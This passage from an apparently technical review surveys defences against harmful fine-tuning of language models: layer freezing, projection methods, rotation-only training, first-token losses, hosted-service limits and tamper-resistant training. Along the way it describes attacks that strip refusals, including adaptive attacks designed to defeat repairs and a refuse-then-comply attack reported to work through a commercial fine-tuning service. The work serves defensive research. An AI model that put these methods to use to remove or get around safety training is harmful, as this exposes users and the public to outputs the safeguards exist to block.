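After the freeze, Lee and colleagues repeated the replacement test and found that the recovery point now lay above the frozen layers in all six models. This is partly true by construction, because the frozen layers are identical to the original ones, so replacing their activations changes nothing and can't bring refusal back.

The distance between the frozen layers and the recovery point varied across models. In Llama, freezing layers 0 to 5 left the recovery point at layer 15, while freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to layer 27 or 28, about ten layers above the frozen ones. The recovery point was two layers above the frozen ones in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, and between two and nine layers above in the other three models. As Lee and colleagues froze more layers in Llama, the total size of the update fell to 55% of its original value, but the average change to each matrix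 still being trained rose to 157%.

Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi kept at most 13% of their refusals even when only one or two layers at the top of each model were trainable. The OLMo models kept a larger share.

| Model | Trainable layers | Refusal | Unsafe answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2-7B | Last two | 33–50% | 10–17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Last one | 66–73% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Last two | 71–78% | 0–1% |
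| OLMo-2-13B | Last one | 90–96% | 0% |

Restricting fine-tuning to the last layer defended OLMo-2-13B against this attack. The result for Qwen is less clear, because with one trainable layer it refused at most 10% of harmful requests, but at most 3% of its answers were unsafe. Freezing almost every layer may therefore be more useful than the refusal rates suggest, at least in some models. It would also limit what customers can teach the model, and Lee and colleagues measured that limit only for the 18-layer freeze in Llama.

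The first layers of the model are much more vulnerable. When only the first four were trainable, refusal rates fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. A defence that freezes a band of middle layers, as SPPFT does, leaves these early layers trainable.

### Why finding a behaviour doesn't protect it

The replacement test covers only one attack, the unrestricted Llama run. In that run, the changes above layer 15 were not enough to stop refusals once the lower layers' output was clean. But training could also change the lower layers, so the upper-layer changes did not have to be sufficient on their own. A freeze has to withstand every change that fine-tuning can still make, including changes that are unnecessary when all layers can be trained.

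The layers between a refusal's origin and the output also matter. If the decision to refuse is complete at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, the signal still passes through 16 more layers, and a change to any of them could cancel it. Lee and colleagues eliminated refusal in the original models by deleting the refusal direction from the final layer's activations alone. The rank-1 reflection described earlier could likewise reverse the signal in a later layer.

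Freezing may also protect an ability that the attack doesn't need to damage. Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the original models' activations to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. After the attack, it still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time. Similar classifiers scored 91–94% on base models without safety training and 95–98% on their safety-trained versions. So the attacked models' activations still largely distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but the models no longer acted on the difference. This supports the earlier concern about frozen layers and applies directly to SPPFT, which freezes layers chosen because they distinguish malicious questions from normal ones.

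Lee and colleagues cite a precedent from work on factual knowledge. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where tests locate a fact is often not the best layer to edit to change that fact.

### Removing directions after training

A provider that has the original weights can also compute the update after fine-tuning and remove part of it. Lee and colleagues tested this by deleting the two largest terms in the singular value decomposition of each matrix's update. In four models whose attention layers had been briefly fine-tuned, refusal rates returned to 76–100%, while deleting two random directions never raised them above 26%.

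The repair's success depended heavily on the training recipe. In Llama, adapting the feed-forward layers as well reduced the recovered refusal from 99% of its original level to 74%. Training for eight passes instead of three reduced it to 35%. Neither change was meant to defeat the repair. When Lee and colleagues designed an attack to defeat it, refusal after the repair was zero.

They also tested a projection onto alignment directions, modelled on Safe LoRA. To check whether those directions mattered, they compared it with shrinking each update to the same size. The table shows Llama's refusal afterwards, with the projection at full strength.

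| Attack | Projection | Shrinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, all layers, five passes | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary, attention layers, three passes | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Designed to defeat the two-direction repair, first version | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Designed to defeat the two-direction repair, second version | 92–94% | 92–94% |

The choice of directions clearly helped against ordinary attacks, but against the two designed attacks it worked no better than shrinking the update. The projection had strong results in all four rows, but it left only 8–17% of the update's size, so it probably removed much of what a customer would want to keep. A milder setting that left 28–79% restored almost no refusals after the ordinary attacks. The designed attacks targeted the two-direction repair, so they don't show how well the projection would withstand an attacker who had prepared for it.

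### Five checks for a proposed defence

Lee and colleagues turn these failures into five checks for any defence that protects or repairs a chosen part of a model.

1. **Tell the attacker.** The evaluation should include someone who knows how the defence works. Both freezing the lower layers and deleting two directions ended with zero refusal under this test.
2. **Report a range.** A single amount of harmful data can make the same defence look excellent or useless. The Llama freeze held at five examples and failed by 100.
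3. **Test harmless requests.** One repair, which added the refusal direction back into Qwen's activations, restored refusal of harmful requests to 98%. The repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. **Compare with a matched control.** Freezing equally many layers elsewhere, or shrinking an update by the same amount, shows whether the chosen location or direction does any work.
5. **Give the defender something to observe.** A provider needs a warning when the defence has failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector from the spectrum of the update and set it to flag at most 5% of harmless fine-tunes. It caught only 3 of 14 cases in which the two-direction repair had failed, and most of the cases it missed were ordinary fine-tunes.

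WSR-Tune still needs the first two of these checks, and we can't predict its results from the Llama freeze. By default it leaves 90% of the coefficients trainable, including those in the last layers, which gives an attacker more freedom than freezing 18 of 32 layers does. But it also protects some directions in every layer, so no layer is fully trainable. Training it on 5, 25 and 100 harmful examples, and comparing it with a run that freezes the same number of random coefficients in the same basis, would show which of these differences matters more.

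## Experiments that confine updates to rotations or chosen directions

A provider can let fine-tuning change every layer, rather than freezing parts of the model, but restrict the kind of change allowed. Some methods allow only rotations. Others steer the update towards or away from directions that seem to matter for safety. Most of these restrictions also make the update smaller, which usually reduces the damage whatever the direction. A good safety result therefore doesn't show on its own that the choice of direction mattered.

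### Rotation-only training

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), can push down the rejected answers so hard that the model becomes long-winded and forgets things it knew. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO also raised the hyperspherical energy of the middle and upper layers, which means that their neurons had bunched together. They suspected that the bunching caused the damage, and designed a method called RoPO to prevent it:

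W′ = RŴ diag(m)

Ŵ is the original matrix with every column scaled to length one, R is a trained rotation, and m is a list of trained lengths. RoPO therefore combines a one-sided rotation with a magnitude-only update, which preserves the angles between neurons but not the spectrum.

In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested a later version on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. To measure forgetting, they trained Llama-3-8B on eight commonsense tasks, then on following instructions, and then applied each preference method. The win rate compares the model's answers with GPT-4's.

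| Stage or method | Win rate | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| After the commonsense tasks | 3.4% | 85.0% |
| DPO | 11.6% | 83.8% |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| RoPO | 13.7% | 85.4% |

RoPO learned the most, while training only 0.015% as many parameters as full DPO. It also preserved knowledge, though hardly better than LoRA's low-rank update did. After preference training on mathematics, accuracy on science questions fell from 58.9% to 58.7% with RoPO, 58.2% with LoRA and 57.2% with ordinary DPO. RoPO's clearer benefit was in style, since its answers from Mistral-7B were about 23% shorter than DPO's on one benchmark.

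For safety, the win rates matter more than the accuracies. Preference training changes what a model tends to do, and RoPO changed this more than unrestricted DPO did. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers would train the model toward the opposite preferences, so a class of updates that can instill good preferences this well can presumably instill bad ones too.

It is also unclear how much the rotation itself contributes. In *ETHER*, Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024) modified the original rotation method for image generators so that the trained matrix no longer had to be orthogonal, and kept everything else the same, including the number of parameters and the starting point. They then fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw particular subjects and to follow a map of where objects should appear.

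| Measure | Orthogonal | Not orthogonal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likeness to the subject (DINO) | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| Match to the text prompt (CLIP-T) | 0.241 | 0.245 |
| Match to the map (accuracy) | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The unconstrained and orthogonal versions performed almost identically, even though only the unconstrained one changed the hyperspherical energy. A third version, which changed the energy more than either but had a built-in limit on its distance from the identity matrix, followed the map best, with an accuracy of 68.1%. It also worked at much higher learning rates. Bini and colleagues conclude that limiting the distance matters more than preserving the energy. Their evidence is about image quality, so it doesn't show how either would affect a language model's refusals.

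These experiments didn't test RoPO or ETHER on harmful training data, and the safety comparisons below don't include a rotation-only method, so they don't show whether rotations would slow the loss of refusals. The algebra gives little reason to expect this, since a single reflection can reverse a refusal direction.

### How projection methods choose their directions

The developers of many open models publish both a base model and an aligned version, which has been through safety and instruction training. Safe LoRA, from 2024, uses the difference between the two,

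V = W_aligned − W_base,

as a guide to where safety lies. The user fine-tunes with ordinary LoRA. Safe LoRA then looks for layers where the finished update fits poorly into the directions of V, and in those layers it keeps only the part that fits. A threshold determines how many layers it changes.

*AsFT* uses the same difference but acts during training. It adds a penalty to the loss,

λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

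where C projects onto the alignment direction. The user can still move the weights in other directions, but each such move has a cost.

*SaLoRA* doesn't need a base model. It runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the aligned model and records each layer's outputs. It finds the 32 directions along which these outputs are largest, and a fixed matrix after the adapter removes those directions from the adapter's output. SaLoRA also initializes the adapter from parts of the original weights that matter for the new task. Without this initialization, it learned commonsense tasks less well than ordinary LoRA.

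GuardSpace works on the input side, combining the null-space projection described earlier with a specific initialization of the adapter. Zhang and colleagues multiply each weight matrix by a summary of its activations on harmful prompts, take the singular value decomposition of the product, and build the adapter from the 128 weakest terms, which contribute least to the model's response to those prompts. They freeze the stronger terms.

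*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a softer version of Safe LoRA and compares it with several other methods. It finds the main input and output directions of V, then splits the finished update into four blocks according to whether the input side and the output side each lie inside or outside those directions. It leaves unchanged the block that lies inside on both sides and shrinks the other three, with more shrinkage for blocks that make up more of the update.

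### What the tests found

The table collects the main results. Only rows with the same letter are comparable, because the models, tasks, data and measures of harm differ between groups.

| Group | Model and task | Harmful data | Method | Harm score | Task score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 10% | LoRA alone | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| A | | 10% | Safe LoRA | 36.0% | 23.6% |
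| A | | 10% | AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| A | | 10% | GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |
| B | Llama-2-7B-Chat, commonsense | 0% | LoRA alone | 7.8% | 59.2% |
| B | | 0% | SaLoRA | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| C | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | 5% | LoRA alone | 60.6% | 83.0% |
| C | | 5% | Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% |
| C | | 5% | SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% |
| C | | 5% | CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| D | Gemma-3-4B, instructions | 5% | LoRA alone | 48.9% | 84.4% |
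| D | | 5% | Safe LoRA | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| D | | 5% | SaLoRA | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| D | | 5% | CSULoRA | 1.4% | 85.8% |

In groups A and B, the harm score is the share of answers that a classifier flagged as unsafe. In C and D, it is the share that contained no recognised refusal phrase, which can misclassify both safe and unsafe answers.

With the same threshold, Safe LoRA had no benefit on the Llama model in group C but worked very well on Gemma in group D. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tried a lower threshold, at which Safe LoRA changed only a few layers and left the model almost the same as with ordinary LoRA. Its success evidently depends on a threshold that a provider would have to set correctly for each model in advance. The task also matters. With 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA lowered Llama-2's harm score from 17.6% to 5.6% when the model was learning to sort news articles, but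 only from 56% to 36% when it was learning mathematics.

SaLoRA worked best when the training data was harmless. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harm score of 3.5% with SaLoRA and 23.7% with LoRA. However, SaLoRA's directions came from 70% of the prompts in AdvBench and the test used the other 30%, so the test requests were very similar to the ones used to choose the directions. SaLoRA did much worse with harmful training data, leaving a harm score of 41% in group C and not helping at all in group D. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce it in group A's setting, found that it did worse than every other defence, and left it out of their comparison.

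GuardSpace has the strongest results in its group. When the share of harmful data doubled to 20%, or 200 examples, its harm score was 2.4%, compared with 20.8% for AsFT and 60% for LoRA. The layer freezes in the previous section could not withstand that many harmful examples. But the attack on GuardSpace was also weaker, since it adapted only the query and value matrices, and the harm score never exceeded 60% even without a defence.

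The differences within group A are also uncertain. The Safe LoRA and AsFT figures in the GuardSpace paper are identical to those in the AsFT paper, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. Results also vary a lot between single runs. With LoRA alone, the harm score on GSM8K was 56% with 10% harmful data, 34% with 15%, and 60% with 20%. More harmful data is unlikely to have made the model safer, so a gap of 20 points between two methods could be mostly chance. The gap between GuardSpace and LoRA is too large and consistent to be mostly chance.

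### A safe basin along the alignment direction?

*AsFT* explains its results by describing the safe region of weight space as a long, narrow basin. A model can move far along the alignment direction and stay safe, but even a small step perpendicular to it can cause a sharp loss of safety (a "safety cliff"). The penalty keeps training inside the basin.

The main evidence is a measurement of how far three models could move along two directions before they became unsafe. One was the alignment direction, and the other came from fine-tuning on harmful data.

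| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.005 |

The models tolerated between 13 and 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction, which shows that some directions are far more dangerous than others. But fine-tuning on harmful data selects a direction because it makes the model harmful, so the result is weak evidence about other directions at right angles to alignment. Most of those are effectively random, and models tolerate movement in random directions well, as described earlier. Most of the space that AsFT penalises is therefore probably harmless.

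AsFT also reports that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But the random figure is higher than expected. Two independent random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.0002 for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and even less for a whole model. By that standard, the harmful updates look about as close to perpendicular as random ones would be. The obvious comparison is with harmless fine-tuning, but AsFT doesn't report cosines for those directions, although it derived them.

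The penalty itself is ambiguous in a way that matters here. AsFT defines the projection as

C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ,

where d is the difference between the aligned and the base weights. If d is a square matrix of full rank, the formula simplifies to C = I, so the penalty is always zero. If d is instead one long vector, C keeps a single dimension out of 16.8 million per matrix, and the penalty is practically an ordinary penalty on the size of the update. Since the penalty did change the results, the first reading can't describe what happened in practice. The second would make AsFT mostly a distance limit, and an approximate projection would fall somewhere between the two.

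In the paper's ablation, penalising movement at right angles to the alignment direction lowered the harm score, while penalising movement along that direction left it high at every penalty strength. These results may not show that the choice of direction matters. If the alignment direction is a single vector, penalising movement along it restricts almost nothing, so the penalty would have had no effect whichever direction it used. A fairer control would penalise movement in every direction except one chosen at random.

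Another variant of AsFT, for users who don't have the base model, finds harmful directions by fine-tuning on harmful data and steers training away from them. If AsFT worked by avoiding harmful directions, steering away from them directly should work at least as well as the standard method. On the news task, this variant lowered the average harm score from 14.8% to 9.0%, whereas the standard method lowered it to 3.2%. This suggests that penalising more of the update gives more protection, although the harmful directions may simply have been a poor match for the harmful data in the test.

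### Evidence that safety has no subspace of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea behind these methods on five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They took the difference between the aligned and base weights, found its k strongest output directions U_k, and formed two projections:

P = U_kU_kᵀ and P⊥ = I − P.

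P keeps the part of a later fine-tuning update that lies in the alignment directions, and P⊥ keeps the rest. For comparison, the researchers repeated everything with directions drawn at random from the same decomposition and with directions from a random matrix.

The aligned models were fine-tuned on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. For both kinds of update, the share of the update's squared size that lay along the alignment directions grew in proportion to the number of directions, k, just as it did with random directions. If the alignment directions were special, that share should have been unusually large or small for harmful updates.

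Ponkshe and colleagues then measured how the projected models behaved. To test for harm, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The table shows the results when the projection kept three-quarters of the directions.

| Model | Before | Full harmful update | Alignment directions | Same decomposition, random choice | Random matrix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
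| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.66 | 3.55 | 3.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.83 |

Keeping only the alignment part of the update, as Safe LoRA does, gave no advantage over random projections here. In the Llama model it removed about a third of the added harm, while the random projections removed about 40%. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along the strongest alignment directions changes behaviour more, for better or worse. The differences in this table are small, so it is safer to read them as showing no extra protection than as showing more harm.

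They also tried the opposite projection, removing the alignment directions from updates trained on mixed data that was 20% harmful. This reduced harm about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced accuracy in mathematics faster. They found no individual layer in which harm and accuracy could be separated, and the results were similar for models whose safety training used DPO.

In a third test, they compared the main directions of different updates with each other. Let the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ be the k₁ and k₂ directions that make up most of two updates. Their overlap is

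‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. Random sets have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, so two sets of 400 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 0.1. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should share it, because one adds safety and the other removes it. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the largest overlap was between the harmful and the mathematical updates.

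However, that pair had an advantage because both updates started from the same aligned model, whereas the alignment update started from the base model and came from much longer and more varied training.

The overlap measure also ignores sign. Ponkshe and colleagues compare the harmful update with the reverse of the alignment update, but reversing an update doesn't change the space it spans. An update that strengthens refusals along a direction u therefore overlaps completely with one that weakens them along u.

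The same problem affects their test of activations, in which the main directions for harmful and harmless prompts largely overlapped. Two groups of points can vary along the same hundred directions and still have different averages along one of them, which is enough for a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. Lee and colleagues' classifiers, described in the previous section, did this. The evidence supports the claim that safety does not occupy a subspace apart from general learning, but it doesn't rule out separating safe and harmful behaviour linearly.

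### How both findings could be true

AsFT lowered harm without losing accuracy, while Ponkshe and colleagues found that harm and accuracy fell together. One difference between the studies is when the restriction acts. AsFT applies a penalty during training, so the model can still learn the task another way, using directions with little or no penalty. Ponkshe and colleagues applied a projection after training, which removes part of a finished solution when the model can no longer adjust to the loss.

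The experiments also differ in how large an update the task needs. Llama-2-7B-Chat already scored 64.7% on the news task before fine-tuning, and a fairly small update may be enough to reach 84%. If learning to comply with harmful requests takes a larger change than that, any limit on the update's size will block some of the harm and interfere little with the task, even if nobody knows which directions are harmful. A size limit would probably interfere more with learning from Ponkshe and colleagues' 20,000 mathematics problems.

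If this is right, replacing the alignment direction in AsFT with a random one should make little difference, as long as the penalty strength is adjusted to keep the updates the same size. If the model trained with the random direction were clearly more harmful at the same accuracy, the alignment direction would be responsible for the safety benefit, and Ponkshe and colleagues must have missed something with their projections. Neither study includes this comparison.

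### Limiting the output instead of the weights

All these methods restrict the weights in the hope of restricting behaviour, but a provider can also restrict behaviour directly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues observed that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I cannot" and complying after "Sure". They designed a fine-tuning loss that keeps these first tokens close to the original model's.

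For each token in the training data, let p be the current model's probability of that token and p₀ the original model's. The loss is

−(2/β) log σ(β log(p/p₀)),

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how tight the limit is. Differentiating shows that each token's gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β).

This factor is 1 at the start, when p = p₀, and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. For example, the original model might begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" once in 10,000 times, and training might raise this to once in 1,000. The factor would then be 0.02 with β = 2, so training on that token would have almost stopped, but 0.89 with β = 0.1. Qi, Panda and colleagues used large values of β for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn new content but not new openings. When they fine-tuned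 Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, about 5% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 89% after ordinary fine-tuning.

This kind of limit doesn't depend on which weights carry a behaviour. Freezing failed because training could still produce the behaviour by changing the weights left free, whereas this loss resists any change that makes "Sure" more likely, whichever weights are involved. But the loss only slows learning, so enough training could still change the openings. It also acts only on the text in the training set, and leaves the rest of the answer almost unrestricted.

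In *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), Kazdan, Yu and colleagues describe an attack that uses that last gap. They trained models on harmless requests with answers that first refuse on safety grounds and then help anyway. The models learned to respond to harmful requests in the same way. They also tested a stricter variant of the first-token limit, in which the original model writes the first few tokens. This stopped earlier attacks that relied on harmless data, but not theirs, because the original model starts with a refusal and the fine-tuned model then goes on to help. The attack also worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

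A limit on weights applies to every prompt but may still allow the harmful behaviour. Limiting behaviour directly blocks whatever is measured, which may be the wrong thing to measure. The table above has no comparisons that include the first-token method, so its strength relative to the projections is unknown.

### Direction or size

GuardSpace provides the strongest evidence that restricting the direction of updates protects safety. When Zhang and colleagues removed the null-space projection but kept the special starting point, the harm score rose from 3.6% to 52%, while accuracy in mathematics hardly changed (from 28% to 28.6%). With the projection and an ordinary starting point, the harm score was 5.2%. The projection therefore accounts for nearly all of the protection, and it still allowed the model to learn.

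Even so, GuardSpace may have worked partly by leaving fine-tuning less room to change the model. It records activations from 520 harmful prompts, and each extra prompt usually shrinks the null space. The harm score fell from about 25% with 120 prompts to between 4% and 6% with more than 220, which could reflect better coverage of harmful requests, a smaller space or both. Projections built from three different sets of harmful prompts all worked well. Testing a projection built from the same number of harmless prompts would show whether the prompts needed to be harmful.

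SaLoRA removes only 32 of 4,096 output directions from the update. This would take away less than 1% of the squared size of a random update, so the projection can't have worked just by shrinking the update. SaLoRA's good results after harmless training suggest that those few directions matter, unless the changed starting point produced the results. But it did poorly with harmful data, which suggests that training can get around such a narrow restriction.

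For the methods based on the alignment difference, size may explain much more. CSULoRA had the lowest harm scores in groups C and D, but its formula can shrink an update severely. A block with squared size E is multiplied by

1 / (1 + E/E_ref),

where E_ref is the squared size of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total. If an update lies entirely outside the alignment directions, the factor is 1/21, and less than 5% of its size remains. On the Llama model, CSULoRA kept only 60% of the improvement in following instructions. On Gemma it kept all of it, which is harder to explain by shrinkage alone unless the original update was much larger than the task needed. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues didn't test an adapter that they had simply scaled down by the same amount.

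Lee and colleagues compared a projection modelled on Safe LoRA with plain shrinkage of the update. Shrinkage gave much of the same benefit against ordinary attacks and all of it against their two specially designed attacks. Together with Ponkshe and colleagues' results on random projections, this suggests that at least half of the protection from methods of this family comes from making the update smaller, though this is a rough estimate because only one of these studies directly matched the size of the updates. When the directions are taken from the model's own activations on harmful prompts, the choice of direction probably accounts for most of the protection in cases where fine-tuning weakens safety by accident. However, the evidence for this comes almost entirely from a single paper and from attacks that were not designed to avoid the projection.

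## Whether the limit can be enforced

A limit on updates protects a model only if someone can enforce it. A company that fine-tunes its model for customers can do so because the weights and the training program stay on its own machines. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train them however they choose.

### What fine-tuning services allow

On a hosted service, the customer uploads examples, picks a few settings and uses the finished model, but only the provider's program changes the weights. If that program trains only a rank-8 adapter, no dataset can produce a rank-9 update in one round.

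Several services already restrict the update class in this way. Microsoft's service uses LoRA, according to its 2026 guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The guide lists settings for the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, but not for the rank. In late 2025, Google Cloud offered adapter sizes (presumably LoRA ranks) from 1 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1 to 8 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tinker, the training service described in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, offers LoRA with a default rank of 32, but not full fine-tuning. Cloudflare's customers instead train an adapter elsewhere and upload it. According to *Using LoRA adapters*, Cloudflare accepts ranks up to 32 and files under 300 megabytes.

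None of these guides gives safety as the reason for the limit. Microsoft chose LoRA to make training faster and cheaper. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time. Thinking Machines describes LoRA as a random projection of the parameters "that happens to be efficient to implement". Microsoft also mentions safety evaluations, which test the tuned model but don't restrict the update.

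The limits are also too loose to work as safety measures. As described earlier, a rank-16 adapter can store megabytes of new content, and even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest on Google Cloud's list, can produce emergent misalignment. Thinking Machines advises customers with large datasets to choose a rank that gives the adapter at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. At the storage rates given earlier, an adapter of that size can store everything in the answers. To keep new content out, a provider would need to do roughly the opposite and limit the adapter to fewer parameters than the answers have tokens.

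A stricter limit would require the provider to track changes across rounds of fine-tuning. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune an OpenAI model that they have already fine-tuned, and the total update can exceed a cap on rank even if each round stays within it. The provider still has the original weights, however, so it can subtract them after every round and check the total update.

A provider that allowed only reinforcement learning would have to restrict the scoring as well. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies the program that scores the model's answers and could use it to give the kind of fine-grained reward described earlier.

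The strictest limit is to allow no updates, and OpenAI is moving to this on its own platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI doesn't give safety as a reason in the notice.

Customers can get more control over training for some models. Microsoft also offers a version in which customers provide their own machines and can change many more settings, but it excludes OpenAI's models. Sample code for Google's service, reproduced by Mintlify, lets customers choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning for a model from Meta. Forbidding full fine-tuning would achieve little for a model that customers could download and train elsewhere.

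### What changes when the weights are public

With open weights, the update class contains every possible change, and the safety property defined at the start of this reference can't hold. Let θ₀ be the published model and θ_bad any harmful model with the same architecture, such as an earlier version that had not yet learned to refuse. The update

Δ = θ_bad − θ₀

turns one into the other. No choice of θ₀ removes this update from the class.

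The developer can still choose a θ₀ from which a harmful model is hard to reach by ordinary training. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning or afterwards. The last two kinds, which include layer freezing, projections and repairs, need a provider who controls the training, so only changes made before release are available for open weights.

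### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known early attempt was TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance". Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, wanted safeguards that would survive hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Their method looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

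Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L_TR is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, and L_retain is low when the model has kept its general abilities. In each round, TAR fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, for up to 64 steps, and measures how well the safeguard still works. It then returns to the pre-attack weights and adjusts them to make the same attack less effective. Calculating the exact gradient would require tracing how every attack step depends on the starting weights, which takes too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights and applies the gradient from the end of the attack directly to the starting weights.

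The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues simply tried to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss spike for the first few steps, after which it fell again. Maximising entropy, which means pushing the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, worked better and kept the attacker's loss high for the whole simulated attack.

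"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise. The table shows the biosecurity results, where guessing would score 25%. RMU and LLMU are earlier methods for removing knowledge from a model.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
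| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept most of the biosecurity knowledge inaccessible, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 13 points. A customer could still train the defended model on harmless data. After fine-tuning, its accuracy rose by 5 points on economics and by only 2 on biosecurity.

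In these tests, TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping a capability hidden. After five attacks on a version designed to preserve refusals, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any attack, the TAR model was more vulnerable than the ordinary one, with 31.4% of attempts succeeding compared with 14.7%.

### When the narrower class is the harder attack to stop

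The biosecurity average covers 26 test adversaries, which differed in their data, optimisers and other settings. Twenty-four used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA. TAR was trained against only six adversaries, all using full fine-tuning. It withstood most of the 26 test adversaries, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that its robustness to LoRA varied.

An average over these adversaries is a poor measure of LoRA's effect, because only two of the 26 attacks use it. If the other 24 had left the model at 25% and both LoRA attacks had restored it to the full 70.5%, the average would be only 28.5%.

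LoRA could succeed where full fine-tuning fails, even though full fine-tuning can produce every update that LoRA can. TAR had prepared the model for the paths through the weights that full fine-tuning takes. LoRA trains two thin factors instead of the matrix itself, so the same data move the weights along a different path. Shrinking the class of possible updates cannot make the most harmful update in it more harmful, but a particular run in the smaller class can still end up with a more harmful update than a run in the larger one.

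Limiting fine-tuning to a narrower class of updates therefore doesn't always make attacks weaker. A hosted service that offers only LoRA can't rely on a defence tested only against full fine-tuning.

Developers can close a gap like this once they know about it. One type of attack broke an early version of TAR, leaving biosecurity accuracy at 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues included that type of attack in training, accuracy after the attack fell to 29.7%. But the developer of an open model has to find the gaps before release, while attackers can keep looking for as long as copies of the model exist.

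TAR's reported durability has also shrunk. Qi, Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that its resistance to 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the earlier, steadier results to a software fault that reused the same orders in training and testing. In the corrected version, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and variable after that. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues brought a TAR model above 60% on biosecurity questions within about 130 steps on average, at four of the five learning rates they tried.

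### The state of tamper resistance in 2026

Developers of defences have usually tested them with their own choice of attacks and measures, which makes the results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test many models in the same way. It applies nine kinds of tampering attack to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with a published defence built in. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general exam. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing compliance.

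The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can make a model both compliant and useless. Without the limit, the search lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the general exam from 59% to 18%.

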